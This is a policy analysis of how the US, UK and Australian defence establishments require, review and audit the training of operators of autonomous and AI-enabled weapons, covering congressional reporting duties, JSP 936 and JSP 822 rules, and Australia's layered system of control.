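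Brandi Vincent reported in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (October 2023) that questions had gone unanswered for months. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review process "with regard to any particular weapon system". Asked whether that was official policy, the spokesperson had nothing to add. A senior official said in August 2023 that reviews under the new text had started, but indicated the details were classified.

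The department had been more open before. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive was issued, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. By then, therefore, the review had not been used to check the training for any real weapon. Routine certification by the services would have been the only check that the directive itself required on whether a weapon's operators had been trained.

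The 2019 answer did not name a weapon, and it may have been easier to give because the number of reviews was zero. A count of one or two could help an enemy guess which programmes were at an advanced stage. Still, the answer shows that the department once thought it safe to disclose how often it had used the review.

Little seems to have changed since 2023. DefenseScoop reported in December 2024 that officials were still saying little about reviews and their outcomes. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department in June 2026 as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

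### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has responded by requiring three kinds of notice.

| Law | What the Pentagon must send to the defence committees | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Section 251 of the defence act for fiscal year 2024 | Any change to the directive, with a description and the reasons | Within 30 days |
| Section 1066 of the act for fiscal year 2025 | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, exempted by waiver, begun reviewing or declined to approve | Every year from 31 December 2025 until the end of 2029 |
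| Section 1061 of the act for fiscal year 2026 | Any waiver under the directive, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days |

The annual lists are the most useful for checking training, even though the Pentagon does not have to mention training in them. Under the U.S. Congress' *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the Pentagon must give the dates of approvals and waivers. A committee that learns of an approval can ask what evidence officials had that the training was adequate.

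The first report had to cover all earlier periods that the Secretary determined were relevant, and the second is due on 31 December 2026. Each report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The reports go to the committees, and the law does not require the Pentagon to publish even the unclassified part.

Section 1061 covers waivers in more detail. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* puts the duty to notify Congress of waivers in permanent law, at section 130g of title 10 of the US Code. Unlike the annual reports, this duty has no end date, and it applies to any directive that replaces the current one. Section 1061 also adds legal reviews to the annual lists, so Congress should learn if officials waive a legal review or if a weapon fails one.

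The notice can still arrive too late to affect the first use of a weapon. Suppose the Deputy Secretary waives senior review for the radar-hunting drone on 1 March. The Pentagon has until 31 March to tell the committees, and by then the drone's crew could have finished a two-week course and deployed. The committees could ask about the course afterwards, but the notice does not have to include its length or the crew's results.

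The bigger gap is that the annual lists never include weapons exempt from senior review, such as semi-autonomous missiles and many defensive systems. A service could certify poorly trained crews for any of these weapons without having to report anything to Congress under the three sections.

Congress can also seek information through hearings, letters and conditions on funding. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Gallego asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm in the development, testing and fielding of autonomous weapons. The Secretary is not obliged to give a useful answer to a letter from one senator, but would find it harder to refuse a committee that controls the budget.

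Congressional committees also judge training for themselves. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee criticised the "slow and incomplete application" of battlefield lessons to US training and doctrine. The criticism covers the armed forces as a whole and does not identify a weapon or course that needs fixing.

### The Senate committee's 2027 defence bill

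According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would write the existing senior review into law. The department could then no longer abolish the review, which includes a check on training, by rewriting the directive.

The bill would also require weapons to allow human supervision and to include a way to intervene in or end an engagement. They would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and adequate monitoring data for the people controlling them. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would in effect ban using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment.

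Weapons that must work under jamming would be difficult to supervise. If the radar-hunting drone loses its link, its crew can no longer see what it is doing or order it to stop. The designers could make it stop searching whenever the link fails, but an enemy could then defeat it by jamming. The final wording and the Pentagon's interpretation of it would determine whether limits entered before launch counted as enough control. Operators would need to learn whichever arrangement the designers chose.

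Two other proposals would be more useful for checking training. The first would require weapons to record the data and logic behind their target selection. At present, an investigator might have only the crew's memories. If a drone hit a civilian radar, an investigator could use the record to tell whether the software misidentified the radar or the crew entered the wrong search area. If the software was at fault, testers would need to find the problem and instructors might need to warn crews about it. A crew's mistake would more likely be caused by the course or the interface.

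However, many attack drones destroy themselves on impact, so their records survive only if the drones transmit them first. Transmission is hardest when an enemy is jamming the link, which is also when a drone is most likely to be operating on its own.

The second proposal is a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its main benefit would come from combining reports from different services. Suppose a drone shows the same unexpected behaviour in one of every 500 missions on average, and three services each fly 200 missions a year. If the missions are independent, each service has a 33% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in a year but only a 6% chance of seeing it at least twice. Together, the three have a 70% chance of seeing it at least once and a 34% chance of seeing it at least twice. A second case matters because a unit may blame the first on an inexperienced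 operator.

These figures assume that crews report every case. If they reported only one in four, the chance of two reports in the combined repository would fall to about 4%. A repository would therefore work much better if crews could report near misses without risking their certificates.

The bill would require DOT&E to make sure the weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt, just as the Pentagon proposes to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. Congress would also have to provide the money and staff for the added work.

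A separate section would have the Pentagon assess how the use of AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". This assessment could produce some of the evidence on fading skills that the services need to decide how often operators should retrain.

### Where the bill stands

The Senate committee's wording is not yet law. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9. The committee sent it to the full Senate on 15 June as S. 4784, but a later vote of 50 to 46 failed to bring it to the floor, according to POGO, a watchdog group.

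The House passed its own version, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. According to the Arms Control Association, the House committee's text would tell the Pentagon to update its policy while considering many of the same issues, but would leave more of the details to the department. If the House approach prevailed, the records and the repository might depend on what the Pentagon put in the updated policy.

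Negotiations continued into the autumn. On 12 November, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported on an attempt to remove an unrelated measure about weapons technology. On 8 December, Responsible Statecraft's *Bombshell* (2026) reported that negotiators had dropped measures on US-Israel integration, which suggests that a compromise text existed by then. That report does not establish whether the provisions on autonomous weapons survived.

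The final wording may not appear under the Senate bill's number. Committee leaders have often settled recent defence bills among themselves, without a formal conference between the two chambers. They released the previous year's agreement as an amendment to an unrelated bill, S. 1071, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

### Internal review or outside audit

The best argument for secrecy is that the facts operators most need to know are also useful to an enemy. For example, the crew of the radar-hunting drone should know before launch whether it tends to confuse radars that are close together. If the Pentagon published that weakness, an enemy could protect military radars by putting decoys beside them.

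Internal reviewers can study such results in full. They are also more likely to know how the weapon fits into an operation, and they can ask for changes before a design is final. An outside auditor usually arrives later and may need months to understand the weapon.

The Patriot record is the best argument for outside audits. The Army's own tests had exposed the training problems, but officials mostly ignored them, so more internal evidence might not have helped. An auditor who reported to Congress could at least have made the findings harder to ignore.

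Outside audits can also do harm if they measure the wrong thing, as the Army's drill-based evaluations of Patriot crews did. An audit that only counted certificates would encourage the services to issue more of them. Auditors would need to look at how crews handle false alarms and unfamiliar situations, which takes expertise and access to a simulator.

Secrecy is a stronger reason to limit what auditors publish than to deny them access. GAO and the Inspector General have staff with security clearances and can give classified findings to congressional committees. The Pentagon could also publish facts of little use to an enemy, such as when a service last reviewed a course, how many operators failed their first test, and whether the service has a policy on retraining after software updates. Current failure rates might reveal that a particular unit was unready, but totals for a whole service,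 published a year late, would carry little risk.

An outside check seems most valuable for weapons exempt from senior review, because the service may otherwise be the only body that examines the training. GAO could start with one homing missile and one defensive system, and compare their operators' certificates with the results of surprise exercises.

### A checklist for inspectors

An inspector should choose which operators' records to examine, because the service could pick its best-run unit. The sample does not have to be large. If 20 of a weapon's 200 operators have no valid certificate, a random sample of 27 records has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of 10 has about a 66% chance. If the inspector finds one, a larger sample would show how common the problem is.

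The directive does not require most of the documents below, so a missing document is not always a breach, but the service would have to show in some other way that it had done the work.

| What to check | Paragraph | Document that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector is using the current rules | None | The dated directive from the Pentagon's official list, and any notice of changes sent to Congress |
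| The service has put the weapon in the right category | 1.1 and glossary | Technical description, list of operating modes, and any TTPs on which the category depends |
| An exempt weapon has a recorded reason for its exemption | 2.2.b | Two written determinations, one from before formal development and one from before fielding |
| A weapon without an exemption has approval | 4.1 and 4.2 | Both senior approvals, or the Deputy Secretary's waiver and the notice to Congress |
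| Lawyers have reviewed the weapon | 2.9.c | Completed legal review covering the current version |
| The training fits this weapon | 1.2.a.(1) and 2.9.b.(8) | Syllabus matched line by line against the limits in the test reports |
| Trained operators can understand the controls | 1.2.a.(3) | Results of a trial using people who took only the standard course |
| The service has certified its operators | 2.9.b.(7) | Signed certification, with each operator's name, date, test results and software version |
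| Operators can apply the law and the expected rules of engagement | 2.9.b.(7) | Scored exercises in which the right decision is sometimes to hold fire |
| Commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do | 2.9.b.(8) | Commanders' course records and results from a planning exercise |
| The service reviews the training | 2.9.b.(8) | Dated reviews listing what the service changed and why |
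| Software changes reach the instructors | 2.9.b.(8) and 3.c | Test report on the new version, with a signed decision on whether to retrain operators |
| Someone watches for changes in operating conditions | 2.9.b.(3) and 3.d | Monitoring plan, recent reports and any resulting requests for more tests |
| Commanders use the weapon as its crews trained to use it | 2.12.a | Mission orders and weapon logs compared with the syllabus |

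## Meeting the United Kingdom's requirements under JSP 936

The British Ministry of Defence (MOD) sets its rules for training people to use AI-enabled weapons in JSP 936, its policy on all military AI. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is an MOD policy document that applies to the Royal Navy, the Army, the Royal Air Force and the ministry's civilian staff. The MOD can change a JSP without a vote in Parliament because it is not a statute.

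Part 1 of the policy, the MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), contains the compulsory rules, and Part 2 gives guidance. Version 1.1 of Part 1 dates from November 2024. The MOD undertook to review it at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, and anyone citing a paragraph number should check for a newer version.

### What JSP 936 covers

JSP 936 loosely describes AI as machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially when they learn how to do so from data (paragraph 3). Paragraph 11 gives examples of what the policy covers, including software that recognises objects in surveillance images, learning algorithms in autonomous systems, and tools that suggest courses of action to commanders. It excludes public search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools.

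JSP 936 applies to decision-support systems as well as weapons. For example, headquarters software that ranks buildings as targets falls outside Directive 3000.09 but within JSP 936, so the officer who relies on it needs training. For a homing missile whose seeker uses no AI, the US directive requires certified operators, but JSP 936 does not apply. British crews still need training on the missile, but only under the MOD's general training rules, JSP 822.

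It is not always clear whether a weapon contains AI. A radar-hunting drone, for example, might compare the signals it receives with a fixed list, without having learned anything from data. Paragraph 32 distinguishes autonomous systems, which choose between courses of action, from automated ones, which carry out only pre-programmed actions. But the policy's chart of AI techniques also includes older rule-based "expert systems", and paragraph 12 leaves doubtful cases to judgement. A project team that decides its weapon contains no AI would be wise to record why, because none of the duties in JSP 936 would then apply.

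New projects must apply the policy from the start. For AI already in service, teams should comply as far as possible and must assess the risk where they cannot (paragraphs 13 and 18).

### What "must" happen and what "should"

JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice, which staff are to apply as far as possible. The table sorts the rules that matter most to operators by this distinction.

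| Paragraph | Rule | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Preface 7 | The person each organisation nominates to oversee staff competence consults its senior officer for responsible AI about training | Must |
| 61 | Identify everyone who interacts with the AI and work out how well each group needs to understand it | Must |
| 75 | Define the conditions in which the AI can operate and tell operators what they are | Must |
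| 122 | Involve users in developing and testing the system, including software updates | Must |
| 125 | Analyse which functions belong to people and which to the AI, in every mode | Must |
| 129 | Train users on a wide variety of scenarios, including unusual ones | "Essential" |
| 130 | Consider users' need to understand the system's behaviour and limits, and to trust it the right amount | Should |
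| 180 | Have an expert check the AI's output when it supports important or risky decisions | Should |
| 184 | Analyse what competence each AI role requires | Should |
| 185 | Train and supervise all staff until they are competent | Must |
| 186 | Bring in outside help where the MOD lacks competence | Must |

JSP 936 makes training compulsory but only recommends most of the detail about what to teach. Paragraph 185 calls for "appropriate" training until staff reach "sufficient" competence, and the policy defines neither word. The MOD acknowledged in paragraph 182 that it had no set competency profiles for AI roles.

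Paragraph 129 would help course writers most, but it is unclear whether it is compulsory. It calls for scenarios that put the crew and the machine under stress and force them to fall back on other ways of working. The false alarm that led a US Patriot crew to shoot down an RAF Tornado in 2003 would be a good example. The paragraph uses the word "essential" rather than "must" or "should". An inspector could reasonably read that as compulsory, but a project team short of time could cite the preface to argue otherwise.

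Paragraph 130 asks analysts to consider how users can "calibrate their trust", which means matching their confidence to the system's reliability in particular conditions. Suppose the radar-hunting drone identifies radars correctly 98% of the time over desert and 80% of the time near a busy port, and its operators expect 95% in both places. They underestimate its accuracy by 3 percentage points over desert and overestimate it by 15 near the port. A test split equally between the two settings would show a gap of only 6 points, because the drone's average accuracy would be 89%. Instructors therefore need to test operators' trust separately for each setting.

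The rules on a system's limits are firmer. JSP 936 uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions an AI system is designed to handle. Teams must clearly define the approved conditions and constrain what the system does, for example by limiting where or for how long it operates. They must also monitor the surroundings and the AI's performance in use (paragraphs 177 to 180). If a system in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must take it out of service until the right level of command has reviewed it (paragraph 91).

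These rules give instructors written limits to teach. Paragraph 58 also requires a written account of where people are involved in each agreed use of the system and who is responsible for that use. If the RAF moved the drone from desert to coast, it would have to re-examine that account, and that would be a good time to review the course as well.

The MOD accepts that it may be impossible to explain why a learned system made a particular decision. Paragraph 60 instead relies on testing to establish the overall level of risk, and testing has the same weakness in Britain as in the United States.

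Even the compulsory rules are less strict than they look. The cover note describes the policy as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will. This is more honest than pretending every project could comply at once, but the note sets no deadline, so a project could spend years working towards compliance.

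### Turning a training need into a course

JSP 936 sets out what users of AI need to understand, but not how to build a course. The armed forces do that using JSP 822, which covers all British defence training. The public version of JSP 936 does not list JSP 822 among its related policies, but paragraph 130 refers to "Training Needs Analysis", which is the first stage of the JSP 822 process.

The process has four stages: analysis, design, delivery and assurance. MOD's *Defence Individual Training* (February 2024), Volume 2 of JSP 822, describes them. MOD's *Defence direction and guidance for training and education (JSP 822)* lists updates as late as November 2025, so course designers should check for newer text.

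Under JSP 822, a Training Requirements Authority represents the units that will employ the operators, sets the training requirement and later judges whether the course met it. A separate Training Delivery Authority is responsible for delivering the course. Both belong to the MOD, but the Training Requirements Authority has a reason to object to poor training because its own units will receive the operators.

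Suppose the RAF buys a version of the radar-hunting drone that has learned from examples to recognise radars. Because the equipment is new, the RAF must examine whether it needs new training. If so, analysts break the operator's role into tasks and can rate each for difficulty, importance and frequency. Entering a search area is easy and frequent. Recalling the drone because a civilian radar has unexpectedly started transmitting is difficult, important and rare, so operators will need to practise it deliberately.

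The analysts then compare what the role requires with what existing courses teach. RAF drone pilots may already know the rules for sharing airspace but not which radars this drone confuses, so the new course has to teach them that.

Each training objective states what the operator must do, in what conditions and to what standard. One objective for the drone might be:

- **Performance:** choose a search area and decide whether to launch.
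- **Conditions:** ten minutes, a map of known military and civilian radars, and one intelligence report that is out of date.
- **Standard:** exclude every civilian radar of a type the drone is known to confuse, and refuse to launch if that is impossible.

This standard is much more specific than anything in JSP 936. An examiner can tell whether an operator has met it, which is hard to do with an instruction to "understand limitations".

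JSP 822 also provides for a "Residual Training Gap Statement", which lists any part of the role that training will not cover, with the reasons and consequences. For example, the RAF might decide not to jam a real drone during training because jamming could disrupt nearby civilian radio users. Commanders would then learn from the statement that crews had met jamming only in a simulator. Such a statement could be the most useful document a commander receives about a new crew, but Directive 3000.09 does not require one.

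The course must have an assessment strategy that explains how instructors will test each objective and what happens to trainees who fail. JSP 822 leaves the pass mark to the service, so the RAF would have to decide how many simulated missions are enough to show that an operator is competent.

The MOD's rules on trying out a new course are inconsistent. Volume 2 says a pilot course "should" take place, while the audit framework in Volume 5 says new courses "must" have one. A sensible planner would treat the pilot as compulsory.

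Instructors must be fully qualified and experienced in the subject they teach, and a supervisor must monitor them at least every six months. Nobody in the RAF will have that experience at first with a completely new weapon. The manufacturer's staff could teach the first instructors, which would fit the duty in JSP 936 to bring in outside help. But engineers may know far more about how a drone works than about when not to launch it.

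Volume 2 covers individual training, and the MOD has separate rules for training whole teams. The drone's crew and commander would need both kinds of training, because a recall order only works if it reaches the operator in time.

### Keeping the course up to date

The requirements authority, the delivery authority and the training provider all sign an authorisation document for the course. They must revise it when circumstances require and review it at least every five years. If the drone receives a software update every two months, 30 updates could arrive between compulsory reviews.

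Other rules make such a long delay less likely. JSP 822 lists an enhancement to equipment already in service as a reason for a new training needs analysis. Paragraph 172 of JSP 936 requires testers to check both the existing and new behaviours of updated AI. But neither policy explicitly requires retraining when a limit changes. The RAF could close this gap by requiring testers to send every report to the Training Requirements Authority, which would record whether operators need to learn anything new.

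### Auditing the course

The MOD's *Assurance of Training in Defence* (JSP 822, Volume 5, 2024) sets out three layers of checks. The organisation must audit itself every year. Auditors from elsewhere in defence should examine the whole training system at least every three years, with no more than five years between audits. Independent bodies can also inspect training, including the schools inspectorate Ofsted and the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

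The Training Requirements Authority must also check, once trainees have had a chance to use their training, whether it suits the job. This check works well for mechanics, who repair engines every week. But drone operators might go years without attacking a real radar, so the RAF would need to judge them in demanding exercises.

Every internal audit must check, among other things, whether the course has current authorisation, whether lessons match the approved content and whether the assessments are valid. None of the compulsory checks deals specifically with AI. If the approved course left out the drone's tendency to confuse neighbouring radars, instructors could teach the course exactly as written and pass the check on content. The MOD periodically adds compulsory topics for auditors, and could add one that requires them to compare AI courses with test reports.

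Volume 5 also recommends giving auditors the power to stop a course immediately if shortcomings in training create an intolerable risk. That would protect future trainees, but it would not withdraw operators who had already passed.

### Who approves the risk

A project team must assess the ethical risks of its AI at the start, and again whenever a change to the project alters them (paragraph 86 of JSP 936). The resulting rating determines who has to approve the project.

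| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the MOD's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A committee for the whole of defence, such as the one that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which can delegate the decision |

Paragraph 89 singles out AI in "kinetic effects", which includes weapons, for special attention. Paragraph 90 is unclear on whether all such projects go to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (the ministry's AI policy team) or only those whose risk is high enough.

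Training can affect the rating, because teams rate the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. Suppose untrained crews would send the drone against a civilian radar in one of every 50 missions, and trained crews in one of every 500. The team would use the second figure. If half the missions went to crews who had missed the course, the real rate would be 0.5 × 1/50 + 0.5 × 1/500, or about one in 91, which is more than five times the risk the officials approved.

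A team could therefore get approval at a lower level by promising a good course that does not yet exist. The approving official should ask for results from the pilot course, or set a deadline for providing them.

Each major defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who ensures that the organisation has proper arrangements for using AI responsibly. The organisation's board must send the Second Permanent Under-Secretary an annual statement of compliance, backed by evidence that auditors can examine (paragraphs 99 to 101).

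RAISOs oversee training, but MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the first public report on their work, says their role is not to test or certify AI systems. They can also delegate much of their work to specialists. Unlike Directive 3000.09, JSP 936 does not require anyone, including a RAISO, to certify that a weapon's operators have completed their training. In Britain, the evidence that an individual operator has been trained comes from the course assessment and the competences in that person's records.

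### What the MOD has reported so far

The earliest public account of putting JSP 936 into practice comes from the minutes of a meeting of the MOD's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, held on 24 May 2024, before the policy was public (MOD, 2024). According to the minutes, the Army was setting up an AI centre to support its senior officer for AI ethics and to build a full picture of the AI it used. It was also preparing its statements of compliance.

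The Submarine Delivery Agency, which buys and supports the Navy's submarines, told the panel it wanted to fit AI into its existing safety procedures. It also repeated the public commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control at all times. According to the minutes, neither briefing explained how the organisation would train operators.

In the discussion afterwards, a participant whom the minutes do not name said that commanders who deploy AI-enabled systems would need a deeper understanding than "a basic training package" could provide. The MOD also told the panel that its budgets would have to allow for training and skills.

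The panel then considered urgent purchases. According to the minutes, hurried testing makes it harder to measure how predictable a system is, and clearer explanations of its behaviour might have to compensate. Such explanations would only partly help operators, because a drone could display a convincing reason for attacking a radar and still be wrong. After a short trial, instructors would know fewer of the situations in which that happens. JSP 822 at least requires the board that governs a course to track urgent purchases that need training.

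By October 2025, 17 organisations had appointed a RAISO, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the UK Hydrographic Office. More than half of the MOD's organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The MOD still said its use of responsible AI practices was at a "formative stage", and a few organisations reported not yet using AI.

The RAISOs agreed in their statements that the biggest challenge was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. The shortage could affect weapon training because the services need such people both to build AI systems and to teach others to use them. Most also said that the wider workforce needed basic competence in AI, and many organisations relied on central courses for this.

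The report is weak evidence about weapon operators because it summarises what organisations said about themselves and contains no figures on how many operators have completed a course or how well they performed. A course on AI ethics also cannot replace training on a particular weapon. Without the underlying statements, readers cannot check the report's conclusion that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity.

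A 2026 research report on applying JSP 936 was more critical. According to PulseAugur's summary, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, it identifies eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence, human-AI interaction and ethics. The report concludes that JSP 936 provides a foundation but needs better methods, more guidance and stronger organisations to work well.

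That conclusion agrees with the RAISOs' account of staff shortages, but it does not show that British operators are badly trained. Difficulties with human-AI interaction could also come from confusing displays or vague requirements.

### Part 2 and later guidance

The MOD planned to develop Part 2 of JSP 936 during 2024. By the time it published Part 1 that November, it had released only early versions of the guidance, and only internally. These included a framework for ethical risk assessments and questions for checking AI systems. *Supporting Resources*, a page on a website about military AI ethics, now lists a Defence AI Ethical Risk Assessment Toolkit as belonging to Part 2. It is unclear whether the rest of Part 2 is public or even complete.

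The MOD has also issued a guidance handbook, the AIPH. The law firm Burges Salmon describes it as an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers and project teams to design AI and show that it works. The firm's article links the AIPH to the sections of JSP 936 Part 1 and explains the role of senior leaders, including RAISOs, in creating the right culture. Such advice may give instructors better evidence to use. But the compulsory duties still come from Part 1, so following the handbook does not excuse a project from training its operators.

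### Scrutiny by Parliament

Under paragraph 87 of JSP 936, senior leaders must review ethical risks and keep evidence of their decisions. The MOD says this will assure ministers, "and thereby" Parliament, that defence uses AI safely. Parliament's assurance is therefore indirect. The annual statements go to a civil servant, and JSP 936 does not require the MOD to tell Parliament which AI-enabled weapons it has approved or how it trains their operators.

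A House of Lords committee has reported on AI in weapon systems, and a House of Commons committee has reported on the MOD's AI expertise. The government has replied to both. Committees can question ministers and publish criticism, but they cannot order the MOD to change a training course.

They can still influence training. The MOD launched its scheme for qualifying military instructors in 2014, in response to audits, research and inquiries by the House of Commons Defence Committee. The inquiries mainly concerned safety in training, where deaths and injuries can draw attention to a bad course, whereas a poor course for drone operators might go unnoticed until a war.

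A committee could ask earlier by requesting the Residual Training Gap Statement for one AI-enabled weapon, in private if necessary. The statement would show what the service had decided not to teach and what risk it had accepted, neither of which appears in the published summary of the RAISOs' work.

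## Placing training within Australia's system of control

Australia treats operator training as one of several controls on a weapon, alongside its design, testing, legal review and orders for use. The Australian government explained this approach in *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a working paper it submitted to the Group of Governmental Experts in March 2019. The Group discusses autonomous weapons under the 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin trace these UN talks back to 2014 in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*.

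The paper is a diplomatic submission, so it places no duties on Australian commanders. The rules they must follow come from Australian law, military orders and defence policy, including a policy on AI published in March 2026.

### Control before and after firing

At the 2019 talks, Australia described a system that "incrementally builds upon itself", according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019). Each stage of a weapon's design, development, training and use adds controls to those already in place.

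Lauren Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, illustrates the idea with a soldier's rifle. The government decides to buy that model. Testers confirm it performs as expected, and lawyers confirm this performance is lawful. The army then makes sure the soldier can use the rifle and knows its limits, and commanders restrict when the soldier may fire. All of these people have helped to control the shot before the soldier pulls the trigger.

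The same reasoning leads to a more controversial result for autonomous weapons. Sanders explains that suitable design and limits on deployment could allow a weapon to carry out lethal strikes lawfully with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. In that case, people could exercise their judgment before launch, as they can under Directive 3000.09.

The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This is hard to judge in advance because both can change from hour to hour. Sanders suggests that programmers or commanders could prevent a weapon from striking where it cannot adequately assess these factors. Crews would need to learn why such a block exists, or they might mistake it for a fault and try to get around it.

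### The nine stages

*Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2022) lists the nine stages in Australia's paper. The last column of the table applies them to the radar-hunting drone from the earlier examples.

| Stage | What happens | What it could mean for training on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | Government sets the law and policy that govern the force | Instructors know which Australian rules to teach |
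| 2. Design and development | Developers settle the functions, safeguards and controls | Instructors learn which tasks the crew must perform |
| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Testers look for the weapon's limits and lawyers review it | Test reports show which radars the drone confuses |
| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | The force accepts the weapon, and personnel train in its use and the law | The crew takes the full course and qualifies |
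| 5. Pre-deployment selection | Planners choose weapons for an operation | Planners know enough to reject the drone near a busy port |
| 6. Weapon use parameters | Planners set operating limits | The crew has a specific area and time limit to practise with |
| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | Personnel prepare and certify for that operation | The crew rehearses with a map of the actual coast |
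| 8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force | Government and commanders issue permissions, rules of engagement and targeting directives | The crew applies rules it has already met in exercises |
| 9. After-action evaluation | The force reviews what happened | Instructors add any newly discovered mistakes to the course |

Only stages four and seven have training in their names, but the other stages either supply the content of the course or depend on its results.

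Training operators twice has a clear advantage over certifying them once. An operator might qualify on the drone in a desert and deploy to a crowded coast 18 months later. The second round of training can refresh faded skills and cover the civilian radars on that coast. Directive 3000.09 does not explicitly require a second certification before deployment, although a US service could add one.

The Australian Defence Force's *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives a further reason to repeat training. Commanders and operators develop much of their confidence in equipment through practical training, exercises and operations, where they see its strengths and weaknesses. The concept warns that people without this experience may trust a system too little or too much. It also calls for whole teams to train together with their autonomous systems, in addition to training operators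 individually.

Commanders need separate preparation because, under the concept, they decide how much human control each system requires in a particular environment. To decide this, they must understand how the system carries out its mission and what risks its methods create. The concept calls for the force to give them technical advice, but a commander with no training on the drone might still struggle to tell whether that advice was complete.

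### When layers share a fault

The best argument for the system is that one stage can catch flaws that another misses. Suppose testing, legal review and training each miss 10% of a weapon's dangerous flaws. If they miss flaws independently, all three will miss the same flaw in one case in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

In practice, the stages often rely on the same information. Suppose half of each stage's misses come from a test report that leaves out a new type of airport radar. The lawyers and instructors use that report, so all three stages miss the same 5% of flaws. About one flaw in 20 then gets through, 50 times as many as if the stages missed flaws independently, even though each stage still catches 90%.

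A fourth check based on the same report would make almost no difference. A fourth check that also missed 10% of flaws but had its own source of information would reduce the share of flaws that get past every check to about one in 200. Pre-deployment training could provide such a check if the crew compared a fresh survey of local radars with the list used in the trials. If they found a type that nobody had tested, they could ask for a test or exclude that radar from the search area.

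Information can also get lost between stages. Testers knew that Patriot tended to misclassify aircraft, but the US Army left this out of its training. More stages would not have helped unless someone had passed on the testers' findings.

Australia's system largely describes how a modern military already buys and uses weapons. This makes it easy to adopt and understand, but Sanders also warns that a force could adopt it in a "facile" way, by relabelling its existing procedures without asking what autonomy changes. Sanders concludes that Australia still has to set standards for the individual stages and work out how they combine. For the drone, such a standard might be a maximum rate of attacks on civilian radars, which would also give instructors a specific risk to teach.

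### Who is responsible when control fails

If many people share control of a weapon, each may assume that someone else has dealt with a problem. If the drone attacked an airport radar, the developer could point to the warning in the test report, the instructor to the approved syllabus and the commander to the crew's certificates. Sanders therefore wants clearly assigned responsibilities throughout the system.

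The blame may instead fall on the operator. Devitt and Copeland cite the "moral crumple zone", in which the person closest to a machine takes the blame for a failure of the wider organisation. Training records could make this worse, because a signature showing that an operator completed the course might look like proof that the operator knew about a danger, even if the course never mentioned it.

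The Australian Human Rights Commission told a parliamentary inquiry that autonomous weapons could create a "responsibility vacuum" if no individual could be held to account. The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* also records the opposing view of Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland. Liivoja accepted that it might be impossible to find one person with the intent needed for criminal responsibility, but said the state would still be responsible for its decision to use the weapon. The subcommittee running the inquiry agreed that state responsibility would still apply.

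State responsibility matters to victims and other governments, but it does not establish who should have corrected the drone's course. The defence force therefore still has to assign that job to someone.

### The dispute at the UN talks

Critics of Australia's approach worry that controls early in a weapon's life could replace human control over the attack. Writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) accept that appropriate training and design are important, but consider it more important to establish which decisions only humans may make, particularly in the last interaction between a person and a weapon before it uses force.

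Another submission to the 2019 talks, *CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.7* (2019), calls human supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements" but "no panacea". It adds that autonomous weapons will always be somewhat unpredictable because they interact with their surroundings. If so, even a well-trained crew will need a way to stop the weapon.

Australia replied that the talks should pay more attention to how modern militaries already exercise control. *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, a statement the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva made before the 2019 session, called a ban premature because states had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The Australian delegation also said that "uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility".

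This is a good argument against completely unpredictable weapons, since no commander wants a drone that might attack its own side. It is weaker for weapons that usually work. The US Army found Patriot useful enough to keep in service after it shot down friendly aircraft. A force may also tolerate more mistakes when they harm civilians rather than its own troops.

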